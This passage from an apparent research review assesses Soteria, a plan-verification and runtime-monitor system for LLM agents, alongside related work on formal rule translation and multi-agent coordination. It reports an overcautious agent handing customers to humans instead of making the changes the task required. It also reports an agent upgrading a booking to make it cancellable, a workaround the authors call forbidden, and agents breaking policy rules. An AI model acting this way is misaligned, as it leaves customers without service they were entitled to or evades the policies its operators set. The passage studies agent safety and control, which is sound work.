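He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs such as managing files and editing documents. They compared it with an unguarded agent that had only the written policy, and with three systems that check calls at run time: NeMo Guardrails (in which a language model judges each call), AgentSpec, and Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table shows the safe success rate, first for the best of these four alternatives and then for Soteria.

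| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

With Soteria, the agents broke no rules in any of these tests, while every alternative allowed some violations. This perfect score was almost certain, because the monitor blocks calls that would break a rule and He et al. counted violations with the same rules. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score is therefore evidence that the enforcement works, but not that the rules capture the policy. Yu et al. avoided this circularity between enforcement and scoring in their study of gates.

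The gain in safe success is more informative, because a monitor cannot complete a task by blocking calls. It was largest for Opus in the shop, where having a plan helped mainly by getting an overcautious agent to act. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It attempted the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that specified the next change and its details, it attempted the change in all of them.

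The unguarded agent may be able to perform better than it did in this test. He et al. set the models to low reasoning effort, and better instructions might have closed part of the gap without a verified plan.

Each model attempted each task only once in the main experiment. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts to repair a plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's advantage over a good monitor may therefore be small for that model.

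### Which part of Soteria helped

To see what each component contributed, He and colleagues added the components one at a time in the airline test. The table gives the safe success rate, followed by the number of violations across 50 tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan and no monitor | 34% / 29 | 28% / 25 |
| Unverified plan | 44% / 13 | 32% / 27 |
| Plan with verification | 46% / 10 | 32% / 24 |
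| The same, with sub-plans | 50% / 12 | 38% / 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 60% / 0 | 62% / 0 |

Verification alone added one safely completed task for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini. The agents could ignore the plan, so proving that it obeyed the rules did not stop the agents from breaking them.

The monitor produced the largest gain. For Gemini, it raised safe success by 24 percentage points while the total success rate stayed at 62%. Blocking actions therefore did not reduce how often the agent completed its task in this test, unlike in some of the cases that contributed to the verifier tax. The plan may have helped the agent recover after a block, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it did not test the monitor without a plan. It also did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, which would have shown how much verification adds when a monitor is already in use.

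With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within eight repair attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The typical plan also shrank from 11 states to 8, because the language model no longer had to spell out every standard procedure.

### Safety and utility on Toolathlon

He and colleagues conclude that agents need not trade safety for utility, meaning task completion. The airline and retail results support this, since Soteria improved safe success and at least matched the total success rate of every alternative. The Toolathlon results are mixed. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 43.

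| Model | Unguarded: completed | Unguarded: completed safely | Soteria: completed, all safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks unguarded but only 18.6% with Soteria, a loss of five completions. Its safe success rate rose from 11.6% to 18.6%, a gain of three safe completions. Haiku also completed fewer tasks with Soteria.

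Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much the broken rules matter. The most common violation on Toolathlon was writing a file without first looking at the folder or reading the file back afterwards, so an agent could produce a correct file and still fail the safety test. That is less serious than cancelling the wrong booking, although writing without looking can destroy existing work.

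The agents also seem to have done less with Soteria. With it, Gemini wrote to files 62 times across the 43 tasks, compared with 281 times without it, and completed one more task. This suggests many of Gemini's writes without Soteria were unnecessary. For Opus, taking fewer actions may also have meant giving up on tasks it could have finished.

### What verification costs

Soteria costs more in customer-service conversations because it needs a new plan after each message. On Toolathlon, it needs only one plan per task, and the total cost fell. The table shows the average cost of running Opus and that cost divided by the safe success rate.

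| Domain | Cost per task, unguarded → Soteria | Cost per safely completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.32 → $0.80 | $0.61 → $0.90 |
| Retail | $0.37 → $0.64 | $0.80 → $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $0.97 → $0.43 | $8.36 → $2.32 |

In the airline test, Soteria raised costs proportionally more for the two cheapest models. It roughly quadrupled the cost of GPT-5.4-mini and increased Gemini's almost sevenfold. Planning with Opus typically took 2.7 seconds per message, and almost never more than 8.

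### When the rules are wrong

A plan that provably obeys the rules can still violate a policy if the rules are looser than the policy. He and colleagues print all 98 of their rules, and some have this problem. For example, the airline's policy is to pay $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One rule allows either amount, and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed, but neither links the amount to the reason. As printed, the rules would let an agent pay $100 per passenger for a delay.

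Two teams formalised the same sentence of the shop's refund policy differently. The sentence requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, and Kamath and colleagues encoded that requirement in Agent-C. In one of their tests, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, and Agent-C prevented it. Soteria's printed rule for returns accepts any payment method in the customer's profile, so it would allow the PayPal refund unless a tool contract or the shop's software stopped it.

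Other requirements never become rules. The shop's policy requires the customer to agree to a change, but Soteria's rules cover tool calls and not the conversation, so they cannot test whether the customer agreed. An agent could make the change without that agreement and still have no recorded violations.

People may also disagree about what a policy allows. In one airline run, an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues regard the upgrade as a forbidden workaround, but none of the 24 airline rules forbids it, and the benchmark gave the run full credit.

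Rules that are too strict stop agents from completing legitimate tasks, so they are easier to notice than rules that are too loose, which are hard to find by testing because they never block anything.

### How often language models translate correctly

He and colleagues corrected their rules by hand, which takes expert effort for every new domain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies translation from ordinary language as the main bottleneck in verifying agents. It reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

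In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) had language models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, into formal planning problems, and compared each translation with a correct version. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatically valid and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For most of the rest, a planner could have produced a correct plan for a task that nobody had requested. The best model, which the researchers had trained for this kind of translation, described the right problem 34.2% of the time.

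Some of the errors were minor. The models often assigned types to objects in domains that did not use them, and their scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues did not count this mistake.

Later studies report very different rates. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested newer models on goals written by employees of a video game testing company. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* measured translation into temporal logic.

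| Study | What the model translated | Model | Grammatically valid | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Whole planning problems | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Requirements | GPT-4o, with five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| *LTLGuard* | Requirements | Mistral-Nemo-12B, with grammar constraints and examples | 92.8% | 67.1% |
| Balyo and colleagues | Goals only | Six models from 2025 | Over 99% | 92–96% |

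Balyo and colleagues set an easier task, in which the models received a complete description of the domain and had to translate only the goal. Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed in that domain, and the models only had to recognise this. Even so, each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 impossible requests. Such mistakes are dangerous because the result looks like a successful translation.

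*Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns against relying on its own figures. It rates the evidence with GRADE, a method from medicine whose levels run from High to Very Low. Seven of its nine main claims are rated Very Low, including the PDDL figure and the verifier tax, and none is rated High. A Very Low rating means that further studies are likely to find substantially different numbers, as Balyo and colleagues did for a narrower task. In addition, one person selected most of the survey's studies, and a later check found 11 relevant ones missing.

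### Other kinds of guarantee

Agent-C enforces its rules one call at a time, without a plan. This avoids the work of planning, but Agent-C cannot detect whether a permitted call will make a later step impossible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists verified replanning, in which the system generates a new stretch of plan that satisfies the rules after a violation, as an open problem. Soteria solves part of this problem by verifying a new plan after each customer message, but after a block it offers only the remaining branches of the current plan.

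When several agents work together, they can also get stuck waiting for one another. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, prevent this with a language for writing plans. A person or model writes a single workflow covering all the agents, and software derives a separate program for each agent. Every message has a matching step at which another agent receives it. One agent makes each decision and informs the others that need to know. Bollig and colleagues proved in Lean that the resulting programs cannot deadlock, even if a language model has just written the workflow.

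This method would have prevented a deadlock like the Remote Agent's, because messages wait in a queue until the receiver reads them. But the workflows may contain loops, so two agents that exchange opinions until they agree could continue forever. The proof also doesn't cover whether the models' answers are good or whether the task succeeds.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves only safety and leaves liveness to a separate paper. In Sterling's architecture, agents propose changes, and a central component accepts only those that preserve every invariant. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it, so the central component accepts the first proposal and rejects the second. This keeps spending within the budget,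 but the second agent can never complete its purchase unless someone adds money or finds a cheaper option.
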